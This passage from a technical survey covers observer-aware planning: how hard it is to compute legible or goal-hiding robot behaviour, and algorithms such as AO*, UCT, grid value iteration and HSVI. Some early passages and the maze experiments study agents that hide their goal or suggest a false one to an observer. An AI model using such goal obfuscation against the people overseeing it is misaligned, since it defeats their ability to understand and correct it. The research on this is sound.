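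On the nine-cell grid, efficient robots heading for A or B can both go north twice, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 2. A wall between the centre and the top middle cell reduces it to 1. A wall directly above the starting cell reduces it to 0, because an efficient robot must then first go west for A or east for B. Neither route becomes longer. This wall also makes it harder to hide the goal by behaving identically, because robots with different goals can take the same first step only if one of them takes two extra steps.

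The measure is harder to apply to agents that are willing to waste effort, because they can wander indefinitely. Keren and colleagues therefore limit how much longer a path can be than the shortest one.

Masters and Sardina point out that such changes can also make simulation easier, because an agent can begin to imitate a false goal sooner. Before the designer adds the wall, a first step east raises a naive observer's belief in B to 0.82. With the wall in place, the same step raises that belief to 0.90 if the observer still expects a wasteful step with probability 0.10. A robot that wants A and can spare two extra steps can therefore suggest B more convincingly than before.

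## How hard observer-aware planning is to compute

All the behaviours described so far come from finding a policy with a high value. Complexity theory classifies such tasks by how fast the time or memory they need grows with the size of the problem. Its classes apply to yes-or-no questions, so Miura and Zilberstein ask whether a given OAMDP with a Bayesian observer has a policy whose value over H steps is at least K. The policy may depend on the whole history. A program that can answer this question can also approximate the best value by answering it repeatedly for different values of K. Each answer can halve the range that contains the best value, so twenty answers narrow it to about a millionth of its original width.

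A problem is in the class *P* if some program always solves it in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. An ordinary MDP with a short horizon is in P, because the planner can work backwards from the last step and evaluate each action in each state once per step. With nine cells, three actions and twenty steps, this takes 540 evaluations.

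The class *NP* contains problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Finding the proof may take much longer. A well-known example is *3SAT*, where the input is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" and the question is whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Checking one setting is easy, but n variables have 2ⁿ possible settings.

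*PSPACE* is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. P lies within NP, and NP within PSPACE. Most researchers believe that all three classes are different, but no one has proved it. A problem is *hard* for a class if a program can translate any problem in the class into it in polynomial time, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

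Miura and Zilberstein proved in 2021 that their decision problem for observer-aware Markov decision processes (OAMDPs) is PSPACE-complete. No planner can therefore solve every OAMDP in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE.

### One branch at a time

To show that the question is in PSPACE, we can represent everything that could happen as a tree that starts from the first state and branches for every action and every next state. On a slippery grid with three actions and two outcomes for each, the tree for 20 steps has 6²⁰ complete runs, or about 3.7 quadrillion. That is too many to store, but a program can explore them one at a time.

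At each point in the tree, the program calculates

V(s, b, t) = max [ R(s, a, b) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′, b′, t + 1) ],

where the maximum is over the actions a, the sum is over the next states s′, and b′ is the observer's new belief. To find V for a next state, the program goes one level deeper. When it has finished a branch, it keeps the branch's value and reuses the rest of the memory. At each of the 20 levels it only has to remember the state, the belief, which action and outcome it is working on, and the best total so far. The memory it needs grows with the depth of the tree, not with the number of branches.

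In Miura and Zilberstein's own proof, the program guesses an action at each point instead of trying them all. The proof then uses a known theorem that guessing does not let a program solve more problems with polynomial memory.

The result requires the horizon to be polynomial in the size of the input. A horizon of one million takes only seven digits to write, but the program would have to store a million levels. If the agent discounts later rewards, a much shorter horizon may be good enough. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the rewards from step 100 onwards change the value by less than 0.0003 in total.

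The program must also calculate the reward in polynomial memory. This is rarely a problem because most rewards in this field are simple formulas, but some give values with infinitely many digits. With three or more types, for example, the Euclidean distance between two beliefs usually involves a square root. A planner has to round such rewards, so strictly speaking the theorem applies to the rounded problem.

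The input includes a table of the observer's probabilities for each action and next state. For the standard belief function, the planner can fill in this table in polynomial time, again apart from rounding.

### Turning a formula into a planning problem

Miura and Zilberstein show that the question is PSPACE-hard by translating *QSAT*, the standard PSPACE-complete problem, into it. QSAT is the problem of deciding whether a statement such as "there is an x₁ such that for all x₂, x₁ or x₂" is true, where each variable can be true or false. It resembles a game in which one player chooses the "there is" variables to make the formula true and an opponent chooses the "for all" variables to make it false.

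In the translation, the agent goes through the variables in order, one per step. Each variable xᵢ has two states, tᵢ for true and fᵢ for false. At a "there is" variable, the agent's action determines which state comes next. At a "for all" variable, each state has probability 1/2 whatever the agent does. After the last variable, the agent moves to a final state.

The state shows only the latest variable, so the observer's belief records the earlier ones. There is one type θᵢ for each variable, and the observer is certain that an agent of type θᵢ would never enter fᵢ. If the agent does enter fᵢ, the probability of θᵢ drops to 0 and stays there. The final belief therefore encodes xᵢ as true if θᵢ has positive probability and false otherwise. The probability of another type, θ∞, drops to 0 when the agent reaches the final state. A dummy type is never ruled out, so the probabilities can still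 add up to 1 when every variable is false.

The reward is 0 as long as θ∞ has a positive probability. After that, it is 1 if the formula is true under the truth values given by the belief, and 0 otherwise. There is no discounting, and K is 1.

With two variables there are four types, each starting with probability 0.25. Suppose the observer expects types other than θᵢ to enter tᵢ and fᵢ equally often. If x₁ is true and x₂ is false, the observer's belief changes as follows.

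| After entering | θ₁ | θ₂ | Dummy | θ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| f₂ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Final state | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The reward ignores the exact probabilities and looks only at which ones are 0.

In "there is an x₁ such that for all x₂, x₁ or x₂", the agent chooses x₁ and chance chooses x₂. If the agent makes x₁ true, it earns 1 whatever chance chooses, so the best value is 1 and the answer is yes. The statement is true. With "and" instead of "or", the agent should still make x₁ true, but it earns 1 only if x₂ is also true. The best value is 1/2, which is less than K, so the answer is no.

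The same reasoning works for any number of variables. If the statement is true, the agent can set its variables to make the formula true whatever values the chance variables take, so it earns 1 every time. If the statement is false, every policy fails for at least one combination of chance values. The translation is also short. A formula with 50 variables becomes a planning problem with only 103 states and 52 types, even though the variables have about a quadrillion possible combinations.

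However, the gap between the two answers can be tiny. With 50 "for all" variables, a policy for a false statement may still be worth 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰, so the proof doesn't by itself show that finding a nearly optimal policy is hard.

### Simpler policies and predictable worlds

The best achievable value can fall if a designer tries to make the task easier by allowing only stationary policies, which assign one action to each state and ignore the history. Suppose chance chooses x₁ and x₂, and the agent must then choose x₃ to match x₁ when the state shows only x₂. An agent that remembers the history always succeeds, while one with a stationary policy succeeds half the time.

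Miura and Zilberstein proved that finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard even when actions are deterministic, by reducing 3SAT to it. In their construction, the agent goes through the clauses in order and gives a truth value to one variable at a time. As soon as a value makes a clause true, the agent moves on to the next clause. If all three values fail, it enters a dead end.

Even with a stationary policy, the agent could call x₁ true in one clause and false in another, because the two choices are made in different states. The observer's belief again records every choice, and the agent gets a reward of 1 only if it gets through all the clauses without giving any variable two different values.

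With the clauses "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and "not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", an agent that makes x₁ true in the first clause and false in the second reaches the end quickly but earns nothing. If it keeps x₁ true, it has to go on to x₂ in the second clause. It can make x₂ false there, which satisfies both clauses consistently and earns 1.

In this run, the agent never gives x₂ a value in the first clause. The record therefore has to distinguish "not visited" from "true" and "false", or the check would wrongly report a contradiction. Two types for each place are enough, because each value rules out a different one.

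The agent never visits the same state twice here, so remembering the history wouldn't help it, and the problem with deterministic actions is NP-hard for history-dependent policies too. If the reward is also quick to calculate, the problem is in NP, because the best plan is a single list of H actions and a program can check a proposed list by running it once. Deterministic actions thus lower the problem's complexity from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete.

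With chance events, a stationary policy is still short enough to write down, but it may be hard to check. A program can evaluate such a policy one state at a time in an ordinary MDP, but in an OAMDP the reward also depends on how the agent reached each state, and there may be exponentially many ways to reach it.

### What about plain legibility?

These proofs use rewards that a designer would be unlikely to choose. In the reduction from QSAT, the reward evaluates a formula that can be any length, whereas a legible robot's reward might simply be the probability that the observer assigns to its true goal. A family of problems can be hard even though many of its members are easy, so the theorems do not establish how hard planning is with simple legibility rewards.

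The translation also depends on the types having different transition functions, so that a chance event can be possible for one type and impossible for another. When the types are goals, they usually share one transition function. The probability of a chance event then cancels out of Bayes' rule, and the belief no longer reflects the values chance gave the "for all" variables. A proof for goals would need a different construction.

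As of late 2026, no published result seems to place the usual legibility reward, with a Bayesian observer, in a complexity class. Some related cases are clearly in P, at least over a polynomial horizon, because they reduce to ordinary MDPs. These include the policy-legible reward of Faria and colleagues, and rewards based on Dragan and Srinivasa's formula when every step costs the same.

Rewarding the observer's *log-odds* also makes the problem easy. With two goals, A and B, the log-odds are the logarithm of b(A) / b(B). Bayes' rule multiplies the odds at each step, which adds a term to the log-odds, and that term counts again at every later step. The planner can therefore credit an action immediately with the term it adds times the number of steps left. This calculation doesn't depend on the earlier history.

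For a robot that wants A, with β = 1, Detour leaves the observer's log-odds for A exactly 1 higher than Direct does, whatever the observer believed before. The drawback is that the robot may keep signalling to someone who is already convinced, because raising the belief from 0.99 to 0.996 counts as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.73.

Even with the usual reward, the problem is in P if there are only a few kinds of evidence. A kind of evidence is a list of how probable the observer's latest observation is under each type. Since Bayes' rule only multiplies these probabilities, the belief depends on how often each kind has occurred, not on their order. With three kinds, there are at most 231 possible beliefs after 20 steps, compared with 3.5 billion histories if the robot has three actions. This shortcut doesn't work for the translation from QSAT, which uses a new kind of evidence for every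 variable.

A legibility reward with a threshold can be hard to optimize even with two types and no chance events. Suppose a robot passes a series of junctions. At each one it can make a gesture, which loses some points and adds some amount to the observer's log-odds for its true goal. It earns a bonus if the observer's belief in that goal ends up above a threshold. The planner then has to find the set of gestures that reaches the threshold and loses the fewest points. This is a version of the *knapsack problem*, which is NP-hard but difficult only when the amounts have many digits. If the planner can round the evidence to two or three digits, it can find the answer quickly.

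The difficulty also depends on how the task is described. Persiani and Hellström use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes a task through facts and actions instead of listing every state. Their planner searches for the most legible plan that reaches the true goal, so it has to find at least one plan that reaches it. For descriptions of this kind, deciding whether any plan reaches a goal is PSPACE-complete even without an observer.

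### How the related models compare

The table assumes a polynomial horizon unless it says otherwise.

| Problem | Class |
|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | P |
| Step-by-step predictability, observer sees the state | P |
| OAMDP with a Bayesian observer | PSPACE-complete |
| The same with certain effects and a quickly calculated reward | NP-complete |
| OAMDP with messages | PSPACE-complete |
| OAMDP with an observer who sees only part | PSPACE-complete |
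| POMDP | PSPACE-complete |
| Controlled observability, compact description, no horizon | EXPSPACE-complete, according to Kulkarni and colleagues |

Adding messages doesn't change the problem's complexity class. Miura and Zilberstein pointed out in 2024 that an agent that can only stay silent is an ordinary OAMDP agent, so the problem is at least as hard as before. It also stays in PSPACE, because the planner can treat each pair of an action and a message as one action, which adds branches to the search tree without making it deeper. In their maze, nine actions and five messages (counting silence) make 45 pairs per step.

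The complexity class also stays the same when the observer sees only part of what happens. Lepers and colleagues showed in 2025 that any OAMDP with a Bayesian observer can be converted into their model in polynomial time, so their model is at least as hard. To show that it is no harder, they walk the tree again, now branching on each observation as well as each state. Their proof mentions polynomial time here, but the tree can have exponentially many branches, so the argument shows only that memory use is polynomial. The result assumes that the agent knows what the observer has seen.

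Step-by-step predictability is much easier to compute. With the model in *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors*, the planner only has to solve two ordinary MDPs, one for what the observer expects and one for the agent's policy. This advantage disappears if the observer can't see the state, because the observer's prediction then depends on earlier observations. It also disappears if each whole plan is treated as a separate type. The input then has to list exponentially many types, so an algorithm could run in time polynomial in the size of the input and still be far too slow.

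POMDPs are in the same complexity class as OAMDPs, so a program can translate any OAMDP with a Bayesian observer and a polynomial horizon into a POMDP in polynomial time. The translation first turns the whole planning question into a QSAT formula and then turns the formula into a POMDP. This is consistent with the earlier finding that neither model is a special case of the other, because the translation doesn't turn the observer's belief into a POMDP belief. Miura and Zilberstein don't expect solving the resulting POMDP to be useful.

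### A larger class for compact descriptions

In the 2018 version of their paper, Kulkarni and colleagues ask whether any plan reaches the agent's goal and leaves the observer with at most j possible goals, or at least k. They conclude that this problem is complete for a much larger class, *EXPSPACE*, which contains the problems that a program can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

Kulkarni and colleagues show that the problem is in EXPSPACE by counting the sets of states that the observer might consider possible. They describe a state by a list of true-or-false facts, so ten facts give 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of states, a number with 309 digits. If a plan returns to the same state with the same set, the agent can leave out everything in between, which limits how long a useful plan can be. A program can guess such a plan one action at a time while storing only the current set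 and a step counter.

This doesn't show that sets of possible states are harder to plan with than probabilities, because the two inputs describe states differently. An OAMDP's input lists every state, while Kulkarni and colleagues' input describes states with facts, and ten facts are enough to describe 1,024 states. If their input also listed all 1,024 states, the program could store the current set with one bit per state, and its memory would be polynomial in the size of the input.

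The complexity also depends on the horizon, which can be extremely long in this setting. If the designer allowed only a polynomial number of steps, the program could store the plan and its observations, then check other action sequences one at a time for any that produce the same observations but reach a different goal, so even the compact version would be in PSPACE.

The proof that the problem is EXPSPACE-hard has a gap. Kulkarni and colleagues start from an EXPSPACE-complete problem in which a planner doesn't know the starting state and can't observe anything. A solution must work from every possible starting state. Their proof requires only that at least one of the states the observer considers possible meets the goal. It also gives the agent a set of possible starting states, although in their model the agent knows where it starts.

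The conclusion may still be right for legibility. Suppose the observer knows which actions the agent takes but not its starting state. To rule out a false goal, the agent needs a plan that avoids that goal from every starting state the observer considers possible. This closely resembles the known EXPSPACE-complete problem, so a corrected proof using this similarity seems possible.

### Are interactive POMDPs really harder?

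In 2021, Miura and Zilberstein wrote that OAMDPs are in a "provably lower complexity class" than I-POMDPs, models in which agents hold beliefs about each other's beliefs. Later in the paper, they wrote more cautiously that the complexity of I-POMDPs "is considered to be" doubly exponential.

The report *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) gives an early version of the argument. At the lowest level of an I-POMDP, the planner treats the other agent as noise in the environment, so it solves an ordinary POMDP. At each higher level, it has to consider models of the other agent from the level below. With M models at each level and l levels, it solves on the order of Mˡ POMDPs.

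If l is part of the input, the planning time is doubly exponential in the number of digits in l. For example, 1,000 levels take only four digits to write, but with just two models per level, the planner would have to solve about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ POMDPs, a number with 302 digits.

This shows how long one method takes, but another might be faster. Seuken and Zilberstein called their evaluation preliminary and wrote that a complete analysis would need a formal reduction, like the one from QSAT. Solving many POMDPs one after another also takes much more time than memory, because the program can reuse the same memory for each one.

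If the number of levels is fixed, the argument doesn't apply. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi had concluded that I-POMDPs with a finite horizon are PSPACE-hard, and PSPACE-complete if there are more states than time steps. Seuken and Zilberstein accept this for a fixed number of levels, as long as the number of models at each level is also limited. Under those conditions, I-POMDPs are in the same class as OAMDPs. This comparison is more relevant to the usual observer-aware agent, which is at level 2 and plans for an observer at level 1.

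OAMDPs can still be easier to solve in practice than I-POMDPs, since problems in the same complexity class can take very different amounts of time. With ten models per level and two levels, the I-POMDP method solves on the order of 100 POMDPs, while an OAMDP planner searches a single tree with no uncertainty about the observer's belief.

A stronger hardness result holds for problems in which several agents control a process together without sharing all their information. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, proves that even with two agents and a finite horizon, the problem is hard for *NEXP*, the class of problems for which a program can check a proof of "yes" in exponential time. No polynomial-time program can solve every problem in NEXP, so this difficulty doesn't depend on the unproved belief that P and PSPACE differ.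 A designer could face it when planning for a robot and a teammate together, if each has to act on their own partial view. It doesn't arise with a passive observer, who has no actions to plan.

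## Algorithms for finding good policies

The worst-case theorems rule out a method that is fast on every OAMDP (unless P = PSPACE), but a planner may still find good policies for particular tasks. In an ordinary MDP, *value iteration* stores a value for every state and improves all the values in repeated sweeps. In an OAMDP, it would have to sweep pairs of a state and a belief, and there can be infinitely many of them. Many POMDP solvers handle infinitely many beliefs by storing the value function as a set of straight lines, but this doesn't work for an OAMDP, whose value function can curve or jump. Solvers for I-POMDPs would work, but Miura and Zilberstein considered them overly complex because these solvers track uncertainty about the observer that an OAMDP agent doesn't have.

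With the standard belief function, the planner must first solve an ordinary MDP for each type to find out what the observer expects. The crosswalk model has 1,705 states, from 31 car positions, 5 speeds and 11 pedestrian positions. With five actions and two types, the planner needs 17,050 action values. Miura and Zilberstein did not include this stage in the planning times they reported in 2021.

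### Searching forward with AO*

A planner that knows the starting state and the observer's prior can search forward from the start instead of computing a value for every belief, because the agent can reach only finitely many pairs of a state and a belief within a limited number of steps. Miura and Zilberstein first tried AO*, a classic search method for problems in which some branches are the agent's choices and others are chance outcomes. A solution needs only one action at each of the agent's choices, but it must cover every possible chance outcome.

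AO* keeps a partial plan and extends its unfinished parts. It estimates the value of everything beyond the explored part, uses what it finds to update its estimates back to the start, and switches to another plan if that one now looks better. If the estimates are never too pessimistic, the plan it returns is optimal.

On the nine-cell grid, with the earlier reward (λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9), 0 is a safe estimate because no reward is positive. Counting only the first two steps, AO* gives starting west a value of −1.28, starting north −1.43 and starting east −1.57. It follows west to the goal, which lowers that value to −1.73. North and east now have higher values, so AO* extends each by one step, and their values drop to −1.90 and −2.17. Further steps could only lower these values, so AO* returns west-north-north without completing any route that starts east.

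This saves little work if many plans look equally promising for a long time. In the crosswalk model, the car has up to five actions and the pedestrian either steps forward or doesn't, so ten steps can produce up to ten billion runs. A more accurate estimate would rule out more of them, but Miura and Zilberstein found good estimates hard to design for different kinds of observer-aware behaviour and used none.

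AO* had 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory per problem. It failed on the maze with a reward for legibility and on the crosswalk problem in which the car shows it is aware of the pedestrian. It did better with the blocks, where it could discard much of the search space.

### Sampling with UCT

UCT, a *Monte Carlo tree search* method, samples possible futures instead of working through all of them. Each simulated run starts at the root of a search tree, follows the tree to an unexplored point, and adds that point to the tree. To estimate the new point's value, UCT plays out the rest of the run with a simple *base policy*, then uses the result to update the average value of every action on the way. Miura and Zilberstein used the task-optimal policy, which ignores the observer, as the base policy and averaged ten playouts for each new point.

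While it is inside the tree, UCT picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + C · √(2 · ln N(s) / N(s, a)),

where Q is the action's average value so far, N(s) is the number of visits to this point in the tree, and N(s, a) is the number of times UCT has tried the action there. The second term is a bonus for actions that UCT has rarely tried. Suppose that after 100 runs, Direct has an average of −4.0 from 90 tries and Detour has −4.5 from 10. With C = 1, the bonuses are 0.32 and 0.96, so Detour scores −3.54 against −3.68 for Direct, and UCT tries Detour next. Miura and Zilberstein set C to the current value estimate, which keeps the bonus in proportion to the rewards.

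With enough runs, UCT finds the optimal policy, but it gives no guarantee after any fixed number of runs. Miura and Zilberstein tested it with 0 to 100,000 runs on versions of the maze, blocks and crosswalk problems. With 0 runs, the agent follows the task-optimal policy. They repeated each test ten times and estimated the value of each policy from 100 episodes. They set the observer's β to 1, except in the crosswalk problems, where the differences in value are much larger and they set it to 0.25.

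UCT improved on the task-optimal policy in every problem except the maze with a reward for explicability alone, where that policy was already optimal. Longer planning horizons generally made the problems harder, except in a blocks problem that combined showing ability with explicability and in the crosswalk problem where the car doesn't need to slow down. In both, the agent could change the observer's belief enough in the first few steps that later steps added little difficulty.

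Miura and Zilberstein described these experiments as a first check of whether approximate planning is feasible. Where AO* ran out of time or memory, there was no optimal value to compare with, so beating the task-optimal policy doesn't show how close a policy came to the optimum.

### Choosing the message and the action separately

Messages make the search tree much wider. In the maze with five goals, UCT has to try all 45 pairs of an action and a message at every node in the tree. There are 91,125 possible sequences of three such pairs, not counting the extra branches for moves that go astray. Many of these sequences aren't worth trying. If the robot's goal is green, saying "blue" is a bad idea whichever way it moves, but UCT has to try "blue" with each of the nine actions.

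In 2024, Miura and Zilberstein split each decision into two layers. In UCT (MA), the tree first branches into the five messages, and each message then branches into the nine actions. UCT applies its usual formula once to choose the message and again to choose the action. Each message's average combines the results of every action tried with it. After a few poor results with "blue", UCT rarely tries that message again. UCT (AM) chooses the action first, then the message.

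The split also changes how a playout starts. When a playout starts from a newly added message, the planner sends that message while taking the action the base policy recommends. It then follows the base policy without sending any more messages.

Pooling results can make a good message look bad at first if UCT happens to try it with poor actions. The bonus for rarely tried options eventually corrects this, but the correction uses some of the available runs.

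Miura and Zilberstein compared both versions with ordinary UCT on random problems. The agent replanned at every time step, using 10,000 simulated runs, and they averaged the results over 30 trials of each configuration. In 60 maze problems, they varied the positions, colours and shapes of the five goals, the penalty for a message (up to 0.25), and the weight λ on the task. Each message was available with probability 0.8. Half of these problems rewarded the agent for revealing its goal and the other half for hiding it. In 30 recycling problems, the arm hit the intended bin with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8, and the penalty for a message was up to 0.5 points.

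Splitting improved the results in some problems, most clearly in recycling. It made little difference in most of the mazes and worsened the results in only a few problems. In the maze, 10,000 runs are enough to try each of the 45 pairs more than 200 times at the root, so ordinary UCT may already choose the first pair well. Splitting might help more when the planner has less time for each decision.

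### Rounding beliefs to a grid

In 2024, Miura and colleagues presented two algorithms with performance guarantees, Grid-VI and Grid-RTDP. Both replace the continuous range of beliefs with a regular grid.

POMDP planners have long used such grids of beliefs. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) describes a construction in which each probability is a multiple of 1/ρ, where ρ is the resolution, and the probabilities add up to 1. With two possibilities and ρ = 2, the grid contains only the beliefs (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1).

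In a POMDP, the belief covers every state of the world, and *Planning in POMDPs Using Multiplicity Automata* (2012) notes that a grid over beliefs grows exponentially with the number of states. In an OAMDP, the observer's belief covers only the types. With two types and a resolution of 10, the grid has 11 points, so the crosswalk model has 18,755 pairs of a state and a grid point, which a computer can easily store. But at the same resolution, five types need 1,001 points per state and ten need 92,378.

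Once the number of pairs is finite, value iteration works again. A simple version repeats the following update for every state s and grid point g until the values settle:

V(s, g) ← max [ R(s, a, g) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′, g′) ],

where the maximum is over the actions a, the sum is over the next states s′, and g′ is the grid point closest to the observer's new belief.

Rounding can erase weak evidence. With β = 1, Direct lowers the observer's belief in A from 0.5 to 0.45. On a grid of tenths, this rounds back to 0.5, so the planner treats Direct as uninformative. After five similar choices, the observer's belief would be down to 0.28, while the planner's estimate of it would still be 0.5.

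A finer grid reduces the error as long as the value changes smoothly with the belief. Suppose a change in the belief never changes the optimal value by more than L times as much, and rounding moves the belief by at most δ. Each rounding then changes the value by at most L · δ. Since later errors count for less, the total error at the grid points is at most

γ · L · δ / (1 − γ).

On a grid of tenths with two types, δ is 0.05. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.45 · L, and a grid of hundredths reduces it to 0.045 · L.

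L can be large, because strong evidence magnifies small differences in belief. With β = 3, Detour raises a belief in A of 0.001 to 0.019 and a belief of 0.01 to 0.16, so the gap between them grows about sixteenfold. The same magnification occurs in a POMDP, but its effect on the value is limited because the agent assigns such strong evidence a low probability. An OAMDP agent can choose to produce that evidence with certainty.

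Where the value jumps, no finite L exists, so this calculation gives no limit. In the earlier example of the heavy block, one successful lift raises the observer's belief that the robot is able from 0.001 to 1. A grid of hundredths rounds 0.001 down to 0, and a planner that leaves a belief of 0 unchanged then computes no gain from lifting the block. A grid of thousandths would fix this case but would still round a prior of 0.0001 down to 0.

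Grid-VI applies value iteration to the whole grid, including pairs that a sensible agent would never reach. Grid-RTDP uses the same grid but concentrates on promising states. It is a variant of *real-time dynamic programming*, which repeatedly simulates a run from the start, taking the action that currently looks best and updating the values of the states it visits. If the initial estimates are optimistic, an action whose estimate is below the settled value of the best action can't be optimal, so the planner needn't explore the states it leads to.

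An older POMDP method, RTDP-Bel, also combined simulated runs with rounded beliefs. *B³RTDP* (2022) explains that RTDP-Bel stores values in a table indexed by the rounded belief, so similar beliefs share a value. A user can stop the algorithm at any time and get a policy, but it has no reliable test of whether the values have converged.

Miura and colleagues proved guarantees for both of their grid algorithms. In their experiments, Grid-RTDP also had good *anytime performance*, producing good policies even when stopped early. Its anytime performance was comparable to that of the existing approach without performance guarantees, presumably UCT. Grid-RTDP therefore gives designers a guarantee without losing much early performance, at least when there are few types.

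### Closing in from above and below

For observers who see only part of what happens, Lepers and colleagues adapted a POMDP method called *heuristic search value iteration* (HSVI). HSVI stores an upper and a lower bound on the optimal value for each state-belief pair it visits. As the bounds for the starting pair get closer together, they give a more precise measure of how good the policy is.

Each round follows one simulated run. At every pair, HSVI takes the action with the highest upper bound. If the action turns out to be worse than this bound suggested, the bound drops, and another action may look better next time. HSVI then chooses which of the possible next pairs to explore, using the score

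probability of the pair × (gap between its bounds − tolerated gap).

Suppose a step north on a slippery floor succeeds with probability 0.9 and leads to a pair with a gap of 0.5, while a failed step leads to a pair with a gap of 2. If the tolerated gap is close to 0, the scores are 0.45 and 0.2, so HSVI first explores the pair that the successful step leads to. The other pair's value is less certain, but the robot is less likely to reach that pair.

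The allowed gap grows with depth, because later errors count for less. With γ = 0.99 and a target of 0.001 at the start, the allowed gap is 0.0027 after 100 steps. A run ends when it reaches a pair whose gap is within the allowed amount or when the agent reaches its goal. HSVI updates the bounds on the way out and again on the way back to the start.

In an ordinary POMDP, the value function is convex, so one update also improves the bounds for nearby beliefs. An OAMDP's values can jump between nearby beliefs, so Lepers and colleagues store every pair separately, and an update at a belief of 0.80 does not improve the bounds at 0.81.

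A partial view somewhat reduces the number of state-belief pairs the planner must track, because the observer's belief depends only on what the observer has seen. Every route that keeps the robot out of sight for the first ten steps leaves the observer with the same belief. If these routes can end in any of 50 hidden cells, the planner needs at most 50 pairs to cover them at step ten, however many routes there are.

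HSVI also needs initial bounds. The naive lower bound assumes that the agent receives the worst possible reward forever, and the naive upper bound assumes the best. Suppose the agent loses 0.01 points for each move and up to 1 more for the observer's doubt, and γ is 0.99. The naive lower bound is −1.01 / (1 − 0.99) = −101, and the upper bound is 0.

Lepers and colleagues instead use the fact that the agent can always go straight to its goal. If that takes 12 moves, those moves count as about 11.4 after discounting. Even if the observer is completely wrong throughout, the agent loses at most 1.01 × 11.4 ≈ 11.5 points, so −11.5 is a lower bound. For the upper bound, they assume that the agent takes the best route and the observer never has any doubt, which gives −0.11. This reduces the initial gap between the bounds from 101 to about 11.4.

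HSVI stopped after one hour, or earlier if the gap between its upper and lower bounds on the value at the initial state fell to 0.001 or less. If time ran out first, the remaining gap still limited how far the policy could be from optimal. The better starting bounds usually gave smaller gaps at any given time, particularly for legibility and explicability, though the naive bounds sometimes gave smaller ones for a while.

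The gap closed much faster for predictability than for legibility and explicability. Lepers and colleagues suggest this was partly because the predictability maze consisted mostly of corridors, which leave fewer routes to consider, and partly because the rewards may have guided the search better. The comparison therefore doesn't show that predictability is easier to plan for in the same maze. Lepers and colleagues hope to speed up the method by sharing information between beliefs where the values are continuous.

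### Learning, and reusing existing planners

All these methods require a model, or at least a simulator, of what the agent's actions will do. An agent without one can learn by trial and error. Because pairs of a state and an observer's belief form an ordinary MDP, a standard learning algorithm could in principle take the pair as input, as long as the agent can calculate the belief at each step. The learning methods of Strouse and colleagues (2018) and *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) don't calculate this belief, which makes learning simpler but means the agent can't tell when the observer has already understood.

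Persiani and Hellström reuse planners that don't model observers, so they don't need to build a special solver. Their method works for tasks in which each action has only one possible outcome. For each *prefix* of a plan (the first action, the first two actions and so on), the planner calculates how likely the observer would think each goal is, then scores the prefix by comparing the result with certainty in the true goal. The plan's legibility is the average of these scores. A designer can give the early prefixes more weight, but Persiani and Hellström weighted them all equally in their tests.

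A plan can become less legible when the agent takes another step, so the planner can't safely discard a plan after seeing only its beginning. The procedure therefore works with complete plans:

1. A *diverse planner* finds k different plans that reach the true goal. The one in the tests does so by repeatedly finding a plan, forbidding it and searching again.
2. The planner translates the plans and the possible goals into the observer's model of the task.
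3. It scores each plan by its legibility minus w times its length and picks the plan with the highest score.

The legibility score uses the observer's model, while the length comes from the robot's own model. The weight w, which Persiani and Hellström write as γ, keeps the plan from becoming too long.

Without this penalty, a plan can raise its average score by going in circles. Suppose the scores for three prefixes are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, for an average of 0.73. If the robot wastes four actions near the end while the score stays at 0.9, the average rises to 0.83. With w = 0.01, the penalty for those four actions is 0.04, which is less than the gain, so the robot still takes them. With w = 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 and the robot leaves them out.

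Persiani and Hellström tested the procedure on ten problems from each of nine standard planning domains, with four possible goals per problem. The table shows some of the results for 200 candidate plans and an observer who sees every action in full. Each entry gives the chosen plan's legibility, then its length, both relative to the optimal plan.

| Domain | w = 0 | w = 0.01 | w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
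| Block stacking | 2.44, 6.24 | 1.24, 2.54 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Logistics | 3.08, 3.21 | 1.43, 1.17 | 1.06, 1.01 |
| Ferry | 1.58, 1.30 | 1.16, 1.08 | 1.02, 1.02 |
| Campus | 1.32, 1.10 | 1.26, 1.10 | 1.08, 1.03 |
| Grid | 1.03, 1.35 | 1.00, 1.22 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |

No single weight suits every domain. With w = 0.01, the logistics plans are 43% more legible by this score and only 17% longer, but the block-stacking plans are still two and a half times as long as the optimal ones. With w = 0.1, the gain in legibility nearly disappears everywhere. In intrusion detection, the procedure found nothing more legible than the optimal plan at any weight.

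A larger set of candidates helped mainly by including longer plans. With no length penalty, increasing the number of candidates from 50 to 200 raised the legibility gain, averaged over all domains and observers, from 1.31 to 1.54, but raised the relative length from 1.36 to 2.09. The procedure guarantees only the best-scoring plan among those the diverse planner generates, so it may miss a clearer one.

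Persiani and Hellström also simulated observers who miss part of what happens, by randomly removing between 20% and 80% of the actions and their details. With 80% removed and no length penalty, the legibility gain dropped from 3.08 to 1.15 in logistics but rose from 1.00 to 1.16 in intrusion detection. They suspect that domains in which some actions serve only one goal benefit more from incomplete observations, but conclude that the effect of missing observations is hard to predict.

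The method is easy to set up but can require a lot of computation. With four goals and 200 candidate plans of 17 actions each, the planner may have to search up to 13,600 times for the cheapest plan that starts with a given sequence of actions and reaches a given goal, though it can reuse results when candidates share a beginning. Persiani and Hellström give no run times and compare their plans only with the optimal ones, so their results don't show whether the method runs faster or finds clearer plans than UCT.

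## Tests with human observers

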